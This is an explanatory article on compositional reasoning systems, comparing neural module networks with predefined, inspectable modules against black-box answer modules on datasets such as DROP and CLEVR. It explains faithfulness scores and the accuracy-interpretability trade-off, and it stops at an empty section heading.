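# Black-box modules and predefined modules in compositional reasoning: accuracy against inspectable steps

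## What are predefined modules, and what is a black-box module?

Compositional reasoning means answering a question by combining the results of several simpler steps. To say how many dogs in a photograph are black, a person finds the dogs, picks out the black ones and counts them. Some AI systems do this by turning the question into a small program and running it. A separate component, called a module, performs each step and passes its output to the next. A predefined module is one whose task, inputs and outputs the designers fixed in advance. The best-known systems with predefined modules are neural module networks (NMNs), whose modules are mostly small neural networks.

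A black-box module is a learned module that maps the input straight to an answer, with no readable intermediate output. A fixed set of operations covers only the reasoning that its designers thought of, so a question that needs anything else has no correct program. A black-box module doesn't have this limit and can therefore be more accurate, but it leaves no chain of steps for a person to check. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) measured this trade-off in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* by training one system with and without such a module.

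The same distinction applies to whole systems. *Explain Before You Answer* (Ke, Hsu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of reasoning about images, describes any such system as a function from an image v and a question q to an answer y. A monolithic system computes y directly from a joint representation of v and q, while a compositional system first goes through explicit steps s₁, s₂, …, sₙ. The survey counts symbolic operations, instructions from a language model, and calls to outside tools as steps.

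### The original neural module network

*Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) introduced the NMN for questions about images. Answering "where is the dog?" shares one part of its work with answering "what color is the dog?" and another part with answering "where is the cat?", so the system assembles a new network for each question from reusable modules. An attend module produces a heatmap over the image, and the heatmap for attend[dog] should have high values wherever there is a dog. A re-attend module shifts a heatmap, for example upward for "above". A combine module merges two heatmaps, a classify module picks a label such as a color for the highlighted region, and a measure module turns a heatmap into a yes, a no or a number.

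An off-the-shelf grammar parser determined the layout, turning "what color is the truck?" into classify[color](attend[truck]). All the modules learned together from questions and answers, with no separate training of attend[truck] on pictures of trucks, and they were supposed to specialize as a result.

Even this first system could bypass its modules, because it also included a recurrent network that processed only the words of the question and contributed its own prediction of the answer. This network could supply "brown" for the color of a bear when the image gave little information.

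Newer systems keep the general plan of neural module networks (NMNs). *A Neurosymbolic Agent System for Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2025) traces ViperGPT and VisProg back to NMNs. Both systems generate Python programs that call separately trained models.

### One question, step by step

Gupta, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Module Networks for Reasoning over Text*, carried the idea over from images to paragraphs. Their running example is a question about American football, "Who kicked the longest field goal in the second quarter?", and the program for it is

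relocate(find-max-num(filter(find())))

which runs from the inside out. Take a short invented passage:

> In the first quarter, Reyes kicked a 52-yard field goal. In the second quarter, Okafor kicked a 31-yard field goal and Lind kicked a 44-yard field goal.

The answer is Lind. Reyes kicked farther, but in the wrong quarter.

Each module in this program outputs weights over the words of the passage, and the weights add up to 1. Other modules in the set output weights over numbers or dates. The point of using weights is that no module has to make a hard choice, so an error in the final answer can send a correction back through every step during training. If everything works as intended, the weights move like this:

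| Module | Intended job | Reyes, 52 yards | Okafor, 31 yards | Lind, 44 yards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| find | locate every field goal | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| filter | keep those in the second quarter | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| find-max-num | favor the one with the largest number | 0 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| relocate | move from the kick to the kicker | 0 | 0.125 | 0.875 |

Before relocate runs, the weight is on the words "field goal" in each mention, and relocate moves it to the names. A final module called span, which the short form of the program leaves out, then converts the weights into a continuous piece of text, "Lind".

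The 0.875 comes from the way Gupta and colleagues compute a maximum. The module first converts weights over words into weights over numbers, here 0.5 on 31 and 0.5 on 44. It then calculates how likely each number is to be the largest of three random draws from that distribution. For the j-th number in ascending order, this probability is P(x ≤ Nⱼ)³ − P(x ≤ Nⱼ₋₁)³. The number 31 is the largest only if all three draws are 31, which has probability 0.5³ = 0.125, so 44 has probability 0.875. The module then assigns these probabilities to the corresponding words. Only the matching of words to numbers is learned, not the maximum itself.

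The program contains no words from the question, and the brackets after find are empty. The parser, the part of an NMN that chooses the program, supplies those words. In this system the parser is a neural network. It emits one module at a time, each with a set of weights over the question. The weights pick out "field goal" for find, "in the second quarter" for filter, and "who kicked" for relocate. Every module has declared input and output types, so the parser cannot pass a date to a module that needs a number. The executor runs the finished program on the passage.

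The parser and executor both work on vectors from a shared text encoder, which in this research was usually BERT. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT on a large body of text by hiding words and having the network predict them. It turns each word, or piece of a word, into a vector that depends on the text on both sides of it. Because the vectors already reflect context, the modules can be small. The find module compares the vector of each question word with the vector of each passage word, and its only learned part is a list of weights. With the smaller version of BERT, that list has 2,304 weights, compared with 110 million in the encoder.

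What remains is how the modules learn their jobs. Under end-task supervision, training depends only on whether the final answer is right. For the question above, the entire lesson is the word "Lind". There is no label for what find should have found, and none for which program the parser should have chosen. Gupta and colleagues therefore maximize the total probability of the right answer y\* across programs z for the question q,

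J = Σ p(y\* | z) · p(z | q)

where the sum in practice runs over only the few programs that the parser ranks highest. A wrong program that happens to give the right answer earns credit too. Had Reyes missed his kick, a program with no filter step would also have returned Lind. Partly for this reason they did not rely on answers alone: simple rules gave them the intended program for 10% of the training questions and expected module outputs for 5%.

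### The same question in one step

BERT can also answer the question without any program. Devlin and colleagues add just two learned vectors, S for the start of an answer and E for its end. If Tᵢ is the encoder's vector for the i-th word of the passage, the probability that the answer starts there is

P(i) = exp(S·Tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(S·Tⱼ)

and the formula for the end has the same shape. The system returns the stretch from word i to word j with the highest S·Tᵢ + E·Tⱼ, provided that j does not come before i.

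Subramanian and colleagues' black-box module, extract-answer, follows this pattern. A small network maps the passage vectors to start and end probabilities, and the program for the question becomes a single call to extract-answer. On the invented passage, both probabilities should be highest at "Lind".

That output shows an inspector where the answer is but not how the module computed it. The module may have picked out three field goals, dropped the one from the first quarter and compared 31 with 44, or it may have favored the last kicker named in the passage, who is also Lind. Either method would produce the same two peaks. The inspector can still test possible explanations from outside, for example by changing 44 to 24 and checking whether the answer changes to Okafor, but each explanation needs its own test.

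The difference matters most when the answer is wrong. Suppose the system incorrectly returns "Reyes". With the four-module program, the inspector can read down the table until a row looks wrong, and may find that filter left its weight on the first-quarter kick. With extract-answer, the inspector sees only a peak on the wrong name, with no intermediate rows to check.

### Three datasets

Researchers have tested these systems mainly on a few standard collections of questions.

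*DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019) contains 96,567 questions that crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs, many of them reports of football games. Answering the questions requires counting, sorting or arithmetic on details from the paragraph.

*A Corpus for Reasoning About Natural Language Grounded in Photographs* (Suhr, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced NLVR2, a dataset of 107,292 examples. Each example contains a human-written sentence and a pair of photographs, and the task is to decide whether the sentence is true of the pair. The same sentence appears with several pairs, true of some and false of others, so the wording alone does not reveal the answer.

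*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) contains 100,000 artificial scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, and nearly a million questions about them. Each question comes with the program that computes its answer, which researchers can use to train or check a parser.

### What exactly is readable?

"Interpretable" can describe the program, the outputs modules pass along, or the computation inside a module. A system can be interpretable in one of these senses without the others, and work on CLEVR includes examples of most combinations.

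*Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues, 2017) describes a system whose program is readable, though very little else in it is. Every module that takes a single input has the same generic design, whatever its name, and all modules pass along feature maps, which are large blocks of numbers with no agreed meaning. Someone inspecting the system can see that the program filters and then counts, but can't see what the filter kept.

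Mascharka, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency by Design*, kept that system's way of choosing programs and redesigned the modules. Most of the new modules output an attention mask, which gives each position in the image a number between 0 and 1 and can be viewed as a picture. They use "transparency" to mean that a person can examine each module's output and understand its behavior at a high level. Their system is only partly transparent, because the module that identifies a color or counts objects still outputs a feature map. A person can see which two cylinders the system selected, but not how it got from those cylinders to the answer "two".

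Two of their modules are simple enough to write by hand. "And" takes the smaller of two mask values at each position, and "or" takes the larger. The rest are learned. *Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018) makes every module a Python function. Neural networks first convert the image into a list of objects with their shapes, sizes, colors, materials and positions, and the program runs on that list. Anyone can trace the execution line by line, and the system answered 99.8% of CLEVR questions correctly. However, neural networks still produce the list of objects and the program, so those steps remain opaque.

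A predefined module can be a neural network, so it differs from a black-box module only by degree, in how much reasoning happens between its input and the next output that a person can read. The find module performs one small step, while extract-answer does all the reasoning for the question. In the image system of Subramanian and colleagues, the "equal" and "greater" modules are fixed formulas, while find and filter contain learned weights. They built the count module in three ways: as a plain sum of probabilities with no parameters, as a network of fewer than 300 parameters that discounts overlapping boxes, and as a more flexible network with access to the image's visual features. All three are meant to count, but the flexible one has enough capacity to take over some of the finding and filtering.

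### Faithfulness

Readable steps are of little use if they misdescribe the computation. Faithfulness is the degree to which the displayed steps match what the model computed and used. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that a claim that a method is "inherently interpretable" needs checking like any other, and they prefer grading faithfulness on a scale to declaring a method faithful or unfaithful.

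An NMN can fail this check while getting every answer right, and end-task supervision does not discourage this. Suppose that, on the football passage, find immediately puts all its weight on Lind's kick. The filter and find-max-num modules then only pass it on. The answer is correct and the program is unchanged, but anyone who reads the program would believe that the system located three field goals and narrowed them down.

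Subramanian and colleagues therefore define module-wise faithfulness as how closely each module's output matches what a person would expect from its name. They measure it against human annotations. Jacovi and Goldberg would object that human labels can only measure plausibility, because people have no independent knowledge of how a network reasons. The objection is weaker against an NMN than against an explanation that a separate model writes afterward, because each module's output is the input to the next module. A high score is decent evidence that the numbers a module passes on have the meaning its name implies. It can't show that later modules depend only on those numbers, and in Gupta and colleagues' design every module also has access to the encoder's vectors for the entire passage.

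## When does a fixed set of operations cost accuracy?

The football question about the longest field goal suits a neural module network (NMN) well because there is a module for every step. Gupta and colleagues first tested their NMN on questions like that. To find these, they analyzed a small sample of DROP by hand, noted which opening words went with questions their modules could handle, and collected the questions with those openings. This gave them 20,000 questions for training and validation and 1,800 for testing, about a quarter of the dataset.

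On the test questions the NMN scored 77.4 F1. MTMSN, the best of the systems without modules in the comparison, scored 76.5. F1 gives credit for partly correct answers. It combines precision P, the share of the returned words that belong to the correct answer, with recall R, the share of the correct answer's words that the system returned:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the correct answer is "Lind" and the system returns "Lind kicked", precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. On DROP, an answer with the wrong number gets zero even if other words match. The published score is the average over all questions, multiplied by 100.

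The NMN's lead of 0.9 points is small, and the comparison favored it because the researchers had picked the questions to fit its modules. But using readable modules did not reduce accuracy here, and the NMN was clearly ahead when both systems had only 10% to 25% of the training data.

Gupta and colleagues then added a module to the NMN that adds or subtracts two numbers found in the passage, and tested the model on the complete DROP validation set. The NMN scored 65.4 and MTMSN scored 72.8.

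MTMSN also has a fixed set of options. *Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Module Networks for Numerical Reasoning* (Saha, Joty and Hoi, 2021) describes systems of this kind as predicting what type of answer a question needs, such as a count or a difference, and then predicting the numerical expression directly. Someone inspecting the output might see "44 − 31" but not how the system arrived at those two numbers. The comparison is therefore between a system with many small readable steps and one that does nearly everything in a single opaque step. Both used BERT, and their scores show how two 2019 designs compared on equal terms, not how well today's much larger language models answer DROP questions.

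### Results by type of question

The F1 scores on the quarter of DROP that fits the modules varied a good deal by type:

| Type of question | Share of test questions | MTMSN | NMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two dates | 18.6% | 85.2 | 82.6 |
| Difference between dates | 17.9% | 72.5 | 75.4 |
| Compare two numbers | 19.3% | 85.1 | 92.7 |
| Extract a number | 13.5% | 80.7 | 86.1 |
| Count | 17.6% | 61.6 | 55.7 |
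| Extract a name or phrase | 12.8% | 66.6 | 69.7 |

The NMN's biggest lead was on comparing numbers. Much of that task is a fixed formula, so the model doesn't have to learn what "greater than" means once its modules have found the two numbers. Date comparison works the same way, yet the NMN was 2.6 points behind on it. Some of these questions may not actually be about dates. For example, one question asked which happened last, a failed attempt to assassinate Lenin or the Red Terror. The NMN's program compared two dates, but the correct answer required inferring the order of events from the text.

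Counting was the NMN's worst question type, 5.9 points behind MTMSN. Gupta and colleagues give two reasons. First, the feedback is weak, because a correct answer of "3" doesn't identify which three things to count. Second, attention weights are hard to turn into a count. They add up to 1 whether they cover two touchdowns or five, so the module has to detect separate clumps of weight. Training on synthetic examples helped, but the process stayed unstable, and the NMN beat MTMSN at counting in only some of its runs. The NMN was about three points ahead on the other five types, averaged by their shares of the questions.

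### Questions without a correct program

Gupta and colleagues examined the NMN's mistakes on the full dataset and found that a large majority came from reasoning for which it had no module. Some of the missing modules in their examples would be harder to build than others.

Some questions set a condition on a number, such as how many languages have fewer than 115,000 speakers. The filter module can't apply this condition, because it compares the meaning of question words with the meaning of passage words, and "fewer than 115,000" doesn't resemble the entry for any language. The comparison modules don't work either, because they compare two places in the passage, and this threshold is in the question. Adding a new module would take extra work, but it is clear what the module should do. It would have to read the threshold, find each language's number of speakers, and keep only the languages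 below the threshold.

Nested counting is harder. To find which quarterback threw the most touchdown passes, a system has to count each quarterback's passes and then compare the counts. The modules pass on a single set of weights over the passage, which can mark every touchdown pass but can't record who threw each one or hold a separate count for each player. Gupta and colleagues suggest that such a module would need something like a table of names and values built from the paragraph, and they say it isn't clear how to design one that stays interpretable. For a similar question about catching passes, their parser produced relocate(find-max-num(find())), which looks for the largest number in the text and may well lead to whoever caught the longest pass.

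They have the same doubt about implicit arguments, meaning information that the question needs but doesn't mention. For example, the answer to "How many points did the Packers fall behind during a game?" depends on the other team's points, which the question doesn't mention. The find module starts from words in the question, so it has nothing to match for those points. A person knows from how games work that the other team's points matter, and then keeps a running score.

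Coverage can also depend on the passage. "How many touchdown passes did Tom Brady throw in the season?" looks like a counting question, and the parser treated it as one. But the passage stated the total, so the right step was to look it up.

Missing modules can reduce accuracy even on questions that the NMN can express. Under end-task supervision, training pushes whatever program the parser chose toward the right answer, even when no available program could properly compute it. Suppose a question asks who caught the most passes. The answer is Okafor, but the parser chooses `relocate(find-max-num(find()))`, which looks for the longest pass, and Lind caught that one. To make this program return "Okafor", training has to change how the modules match numbers to words, or where `relocate` moves the weight. Those changes can then cause errors on questions that do ask about the longest pass.

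Gupta and colleagues trained on only part of DROP for this reason, and they partly blame the same effect for errors on the full dataset in which the find or find-num module selected the wrong thing. This is their interpretation of the errors. They did not train matched systems with and without the troublesome questions, so how much those questions reduce accuracy is unknown.

### How much coverage is enough?

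A simple calculation shows how coverage decides which system wins. Let c be the share of questions that the modules can express. The NMN's overall accuracy is a weighted mean,

A = c · A₁ + (1 − c) · A₂

where A₁ is its accuracy on expressible questions and A₂ its accuracy on the rest. The black box has a mean of the same form, B = c · B₁ + (1 − c) · B₂. If the NMN leads by g = A₁ − B₁ on expressible questions and trails by h = B₂ − A₂ on the others, the two systems tie at

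c\* = h / (g + h)

and the black box wins whenever coverage is lower than that.

Suppose, for illustration, that the NMN scores 77 on expressible questions and 61 on the rest, and the black box scores 76 and 71. At 25% coverage, the totals are then close to the published 65.4 and 72.8.

| Share of expressible questions | NMN | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 65.0 | 72.3 |
| 50% | 69.0 | 73.5 |
| 91% | 75.6 | 75.6 |
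| 100% | 77.0 | 76.0 |

With a lead of 1 point on the questions its modules cover and a deficit of 10 on the rest, the NMN needs modules for about 91% of the questions to match the black box. With a lead of 8 points, roughly what it had on number comparison, it would need them for only 56%. So a modular system can match the black box despite gaps in its coverage if its modules are much more accurate on the questions they cover, but the NMN's overall lead was too small for that.

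The calculation holds A₁ constant, which may overstate the NMN's accuracy, because training on questions its modules can't express could damage them and lower A₁. A drop from 77 to 75 would put the NMN behind the black box at every level of coverage, including 100%.

### Coverage and training hints

Saha and colleagues retrained Gupta's NMN on the DROP questions with numerical answers, using about 45,000 for training and 5,800 for testing, and found that its accuracy also depended on the hints it received in training. These hints were about programs, module outputs, and which question words each module should use. With all the hints, the NMN gave exactly the right number for 58.1% of the test questions, compared with a published figure of 75.0% for MTMSN. Without one or more kinds of hint, its accuracy fell to between 11.7% and 18.5%.

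On the numerical questions that Gupta's modules cover, the same NMN got 68.6% with all the hints and 62.1% with none. Removing only the program hints lowered accuracy to 42.4%, well below the score with no hints. Saha and colleagues suspect that the hints about question words mislead the NMN when they come without the others. They also warn that the 800 test questions in this subset are too few to rely on heavily. Even so, removing all the hints lowered accuracy by 6.5 points where the modules fit the questions, compared with 46 points on the wider set. It seems that an NMN can find workable programs by itself when correct ones exist, but does much worse when many questions have none.

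Their own system learned from answers alone and reached 51.0% on the wider set. It too has a fixed list of operations (count, maximum, minimum, sum, difference and negation), and it applies just one of them to numbers or dates it selects from the passage. One such step can produce the right answer for about 90% of the training questions, though sometimes through incorrect reasoning. This high coverage doesn't ensure high accuracy, because the system also has to learn which operation to use and which numbers or dates to apply it to.

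GenBERT, the black box in this comparison, has no modules and writes out its answer digit by digit. Trained on DROP alone, it scored 42.3%, well below the 51.0% of the system with six operations. Not being limited to a fixed set of operations didn't help GenBERT much until it had extra training on synthetic arithmetic and text problems, which raised its score to 75.2%.

### CLEVR, where the operations are known

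A program generated every CLEVR question from a public list of operations, so a modular system can have a module for each one. If such a system still loses accuracy on CLEVR, the cause must be something other than missing operations, such as how well its modules perform them.

The early modular systems lost a lot of accuracy. *Learning to Reason* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2017) introduced N2NMN, whose specialized modules mostly pass attention maps to each other. It answered 83.7% of CLEVR questions correctly, compared with 72.1% for the original NMN running on programs that the researchers had prepared with hand-written rules. N2NMN reached 78.9% by learning to imitate those programs, then gained the rest by trying out others. Without any examples to imitate, it reached only 69.0%.

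N2NMN was again least accurate on counting questions, at 68.5%. Its count module receives only the attention map, which has one number for each cell of a coarse grid over the image, so objects close together can appear as one.

Johnson and colleagues kept a readable program but used generic modules with unreadable outputs. Their system, which later papers call IEP, reached 96.9% overall and 92.7% on counting when trained on the programs for all 700,000 training questions. It reached 95.4% with 18,000 programs and 88.6% with 9,000. Mascharka and colleagues describe this as fixing the performance problem while reducing transparency. The generic modules may not account for all of IEP's 13-point lead over N2NMN, because IEP also took its image features from a newer and deeper vision network.

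The next systems also dropped the program. In *Learning Visual Reasoning Without Strong Priors*, Perez, de Vries and colleagues (2017) argued that visual reasoning doesn't need a specialized architecture, and reached 97.6% accuracy with a general-purpose one. *FiLM* (2017) develops this idea. One network processes the question and produces two numbers, γ and β, for each feature in the network that processes the image. Each feature x then becomes γx + β, so the question can strengthen, weaken or switch off that feature. FiLM reached 97.7% without using programs or a list of operations.

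*Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning* (Hudson and Manning, 2018) reintroduces some structure with MAC, a network that runs 12 identically designed steps in sequence. Each step selects words from the question, uses them to select regions of the image, and updates a memory vector. People can see which words and regions each step selected, but the steps have no names and the memory is unreadable. MAC reached 98.9% accuracy without any program labels. With a tenth of the training questions, it reached 85.5%, while the other leading systems reached between 49% and 55%.

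Two more systems, both from 2018, break the apparent pattern of steadily trading readability for accuracy. The TbD-net of Mascharka and colleagues passes readable attention masks through most of its program, and it reached 99.1%. Its readability helped to raise the score. The first version got 98.7%, and its masks showed the researchers that the grid was too coarse to separate neighboring objects. In one case the network mistook a cylinder for a sphere because the mask covered a vague area. After they doubled the grid's resolution in each direction, the network identified the cylinder correctly. They also penalized stray attention on the background, which lowered accuracy by 0.2 points when used without the finer grid.

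Yi and colleagues' NS-VQA, which runs Python functions on a list of objects, did better still, with 99.8% accuracy overall and 99.7% on counting. Once the objects are in a list, the system can count them by taking the list's length.

TbD-net and NS-VQA needed extra supervision that FiLM and MAC did not. TbD-net trained on the correct program for every question. NS-VQA needed only 270 programs, three for each of CLEVR's 90 question templates, but its accuracy was 74.4% with 90 programs. It also learned to recognize objects from 4,000 generated images with labels for every object's outline, position and attributes. Software that generates images can also produce these labels, but labeling photographs this way is expensive.

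The two approaches are still tied at the top of CLEVR. *NeSyCoCo* (2024) describes a newer system that combines neural networks with symbolic programs. It scored 99.7%, the same as the 2021 end-to-end system in the paper's comparison. CLEVR can hardly separate the two approaches any more, but its results show that a readable design need not lose accuracy when designers know all the operations and can supply the right labels.

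The evidence from this period is thinner for real photographs. Hu and colleagues also tested N2NMN on VQA, a dataset of questions about ordinary images, and it scored 64.9%. The winner of the 2016 VQA challenge, which has no modules, scored 64.7% with the same image features. N2NMN's describe module can select any of the possible answers based on the highlighted region, so the fixed set of operations probably did not constrain the model much on VQA.

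### Human questions about the same scenes

Johnson and colleagues also collected CLEVR-Humans, a dataset that uses CLEVR's images but brings back the coverage problem. They asked crowd workers to write questions that would be hard for a smart robot, and allowed only answers that already occur in CLEVR. The two datasets therefore differ in how the questions are worded and what reasoning they require.

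IEP has no module for the question "What color is the object with a unique shape?" Johnson and colleagues point out that a richer programming language could express it by looping over the shapes, counting the objects of each shape, and stopping at a count of one. With loops and conditions, the set of operations could in principle cover any computation. They said that learning to write such programs from answers alone was an open problem.

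The table shows the percentage of questions each system answered correctly. The scores on human questions were measured after additional training on about 18,000 such questions.

| System | What an inspector can read | CLEVR: counting | CLEVR: all | Human questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2NMN | program, attention maps | 68.5 | 83.7 | – |
| IEP | program | 92.7 | 96.9 | 66.6 |
| FiLM | no steps | 94.3 | 97.7 | 75.9 |
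| MAC | selected words and regions | 97.1 | 98.9 | 81.5 |
| TbD-net | program, most attention masks | 97.6 | 99.1 | – |
| NS-VQA | program, lists of objects | 99.7 | 99.8 | 67.8 |

NS-VQA, the most accurate system on CLEVR's own questions, scores 13.7 points lower than MAC on questions written by people. More program labels didn't raise its accuracy, which was 67.8% with 500 programs and 67.0% with 18,000. This is consistent with the fixed operations limiting its accuracy, although unfamiliar wording may cause some of the errors.

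Before the additional training, IEP got 54.0%, FiLM 56.6% and MAC 57.4%, so the systems without predefined modules had almost no advantage. They pulled ahead by learning from the human questions. When Johnson and colleagues adapted IEP, they retrained only the part that writes programs, because they had too little data to retrain the modules. NS-VQA's Python functions can't be trained. IEP and NS-VQA could therefore only learn new ways to combine existing operations, while the additional training could change MAC's reasoning steps. MAC still made many mistakes on questions about reflections, relative distances and unique objects, but it got some of them right, including one about the color of the only object with a different size.

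### New combinations of familiar attributes

Supporters of modules often also expect a system built from reusable parts to handle new combinations of familiar elements better. CLEVR tests this with CoGenT. During training, cubes are always gray, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are always red, green, purple or cyan. In the second half of the test, cubes and cylinders swap colors.

Readable modules did not prevent accuracy from falling when the colors were swapped. In the results Yi and colleagues collected, TbD-net dropped from 98.8% to 75.4% and FiLM from 98.3% to 78.8%. NS-VQA dropped the most, from 99.8% to 63.9%. Its program and functions were fine, but its object recognition network had learned to guess shape from color, so it gave the functions a wrong list of objects. When Yi and colleagues gave the shape recognizer gray images, accuracy on the swapped colors rose to 98.4%. They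 could fix this part alone because the system keeps recognition separate from reasoning.

The number of modules also affects accuracy. In *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021) varied how finely an NMN divides its work. In the least modular design, a single module handles every sub-task and is told which one to perform. In the most modular, each sub-task has its own module, so "red" and "green" use separate modules. Between these, one module serves a group of sub-tasks, such as all the colors. They chose the level of modularity separately for the image encoder, which extracts features from the picture, for the intermediate modules, and for the classifier that gives the answer. Every network received the correct program, so parsing errors could not affect the results.

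D'Amario and colleagues first used images of handwritten digits that varied in color, size and brightness, and trained on only some of the 450 possible combinations. All the designs scored close to 100% on familiar combinations. On new ones, the intermediate design did best, in some cases by about 15 points. It helped most in the image encoder, where earlier neural module networks had rarely used more than one module. In two of the tasks, training on ten times as many examples of the same combinations did not improve accuracy on new ones.

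On CoGenT, giving a recent NMN a separate image encoder for each group of sub-tasks raised accuracy on new combinations from 73.2% to 77.3%, and accuracy on questions about an object's shape from 40% to 52%. Accuracy on familiar combinations fell from 98.0% to 94.4%. The change did not make the network easier to read, because its modules still exchange feature vectors. Dividing a network into parts and making those parts readable are separate design choices, and each has its own effect on accuracy.

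## What happened when a black-box answer module was added?

Many DROP questions have no correct program in a neural module network (NMN), and for some of them it isn't clear how to design the missing module. An obvious remedy is to add a module that answers the question in one step and let the parser choose it when nothing else fits. Gupta and colleagues considered this at the end of their 2019 paper and predicted that it would make the NMN worse at using its readable modules, even on questions those modules could handle. Three of them later tested this with Subramanian and colleagues.

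### Two versions of one system

Subramanian and colleagues took the existing modules, added new ones for addition and subtraction, and called the system Text-NMN. They trained one version with the black-box module, extract-answer, and one without it. Both used the smaller BERT as their encoder.

The extract-answer module predicts the start and end of the answer directly from BERT's vectors for the passage. It doesn't take the question as a separate input because BERT processes the question and the passage together, so the passage vectors already depend on the question.

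The extract-answer module always outputs a span of the passage, so it can answer "Who kicked the longest field goal?" but not "How many field goals were there?" unless the right number appears in the text. Such questions still need the count, addition or subtraction modules, which probably limited how much extract-answer could improve accuracy.

For any question, the parser can choose a program that is a single call to extract-answer. In this comparison the parser had no program supervision, meaning no training question came with an example of the right program. Training rewarded any program that led to the right answer, whether or not a person could read its steps. The choice is at least visible, since anyone who looks at the program sees one call to extract-answer instead of a chain of modules.

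### How the faithfulness score works

Subramanian and colleagues measured accuracy as F1 on DROP's full development set, which was kept out of training. They measured faithfulness on 215 questions from that set, which were labeled by hand with the correct program and the spans (stretches of the passage) that each module should output. For the football question from earlier, find should output the three field goals and relocate should output "Lind".

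If mᵢ is the total weight that a module puts inside the i-th labeled span, its score is

I = −Σ log(mᵢ)

and lower is better. Suppose there are two labeled spans, and the module puts 0.5 of its weight in one and 0.25 in the other. With natural logarithms, the score is 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08. The remaining 0.25 is somewhere else in the passage, where it does no good.

The best possible score for two spans is 1.39, not zero, because the weights add up to 1 and the score is lowest when each span gets half. For n spans the minimum is n·log(n), which is 0 for one span, 3.30 for three and 8.05 for five. A score of 8 from find could therefore be nearly perfect or very poor, depending on how many spans it had to find. Comparing find with relocate also makes little sense, because relocate often has only one span to locate. Comparing the same module in two systems is fair as long as both run on the same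 questions.

The logarithm makes uneven weights cheap and missing spans expensive. These are the scores that find would get on the three field goals in the invented passage:

| Reyes | Okafor | Lind | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 3.30 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 3.73 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 9.23 |

In the last row, `find` has already done what `filter` and `find-max-num` are supposed to do. This would not show up in F1, but the faithfulness score is almost three times as high.

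### The results

The version with extract-answer was more accurate, and all its other modules got worse faithfulness scores:

| Measure | With extract-answer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| F1 (higher is better) | 63.5 | 60.8 |
| Overall faithfulness (lower is better) | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| find | 13.3 | 8.1 |
| filter | 9.5 | 7.3 |
| relocate | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| find-max-num and find-min-num, averaged | 2.6 | 1.7 |
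| find-num and find-date, averaged | 9.9 | 8.5 |

The find module had the largest difference, 5.2. Because find runs at the start of most programs, its errors also affect the modules that run after it.

If a question has one labeled span, a relocate score of 1.3 corresponds to 27% of the weight on that span, and a score of 3.5 corresponds to 3%. Removing the black box made the modules more faithful, but relocate was still far from reliable.

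Adding extract-answer could also have had the opposite effect. Gupta and colleagues had said that questions without a correct program damaged their modules during training. The parser could have sent those questions to extract-answer, which would have protected the readable modules. If this happened at all, some other effect outweighed it.

The overall scores are useful only within this comparison. Gupta (2021), in *Learning to Compositionally Reason over Natural Language*, applied the same measure to a later NMN and reported 46.3 overall, although its module scores ranged from 0.9 to 30.6. The 46.3 can't be an average of those module scores, whereas 9.5 and 6.9 could be averages of theirs, so the overall scores don't show that the later system was five times less faithful.

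### Could the difference be chance?

Subramanian and colleagues checked the faithfulness results with a paired permutation test. The test swaps the two systems' scores on each question with probability one half, treating the labels "with" and "without" as interchangeable, and then recalculates the average difference across questions. This is repeated many times to find how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one, which happened in fewer than one trial in a thousand (p < 0.001).

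The score has no upper limit, so a few questions on which a module put almost no weight in the right place could in principle produce a large average difference. The test makes this unlikely. If ten questions accounted for the whole effect, each with an equally large difference in the same direction, random swaps would make all ten differences point the same way about once in 500 trials. That is too often for p < 0.001, so the effect must come from more than ten questions.

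The test cannot rule out luck in training, because it only checks whether the difference between the two trained networks would hold on other questions, not whether it would hold if both networks were retrained from different random starting values. The paper gives one figure for each version and no spread between runs, which matters because the earlier NMN's training was unstable on counting questions. The paper also reports no significance test for the F1 difference. A gap of 2.7 points over thousands of questions is unlikely to be sampling noise, but it could be partly due to luck in training.

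### Where did the extra accuracy come from?

Subramanian and colleagues concluded that extract-answer pushes the system toward opaque reasoning but can raise accuracy by handling questions that the predefined modules can't express. This explanation for the higher accuracy is plausible, since many of the earlier NMN's mistakes came from missing operations. But their results don't establish it, because they didn't break down the F1 gain by type of question. Some of the gain may have come from questions that the predefined modules could express but answered badly, in which case better modules might have produced the same gain without extract-answer.

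It would help to know how often the parser chose extract-answer, but the paper doesn't report this in the main text or the appendix, where the section on significance tests covers only the image experiments. Gupta's thesis repeats the experiment with the same figures and doesn't give the rate either. The rate would be easy to get by counting the programs that consist of that one call, and the researchers have released their code.

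How much inspectability was lost for the 2.7-point gain depends heavily on the share of questions the parser sent to extract-answer, which is missing from the published results. Suppose F1 stayed the same on all other questions. If the parser sent 10% of questions to extract-answer, F1 on those questions must have risen by 27 points on average, and 90% of answers would still come with a chain of steps. If it sent 50%, the average gain was only 5.4 points, and half of the answers would come with no steps. The first would be a good trade-off for many uses and the second a poor one, and the published results are consistent with both.

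Even with extract-answer, Text-NMN remained well behind systems built without modules. MTMSN had scored 72.8 on the same development set, 12 points above Text-NMN without extract-answer, so the new module closed less than a quarter of that gap. Adding one opaque module evidently doesn't make a modular system as accurate as one designed around opaque prediction. One likely reason is that extract-answer can't count or calculate, while MTMSN has separate ways of predicting counts and arithmetic. Expert humans reach 96.4 on DROP, according to Dua and colleagues.

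### What did the faithfulness score measure?

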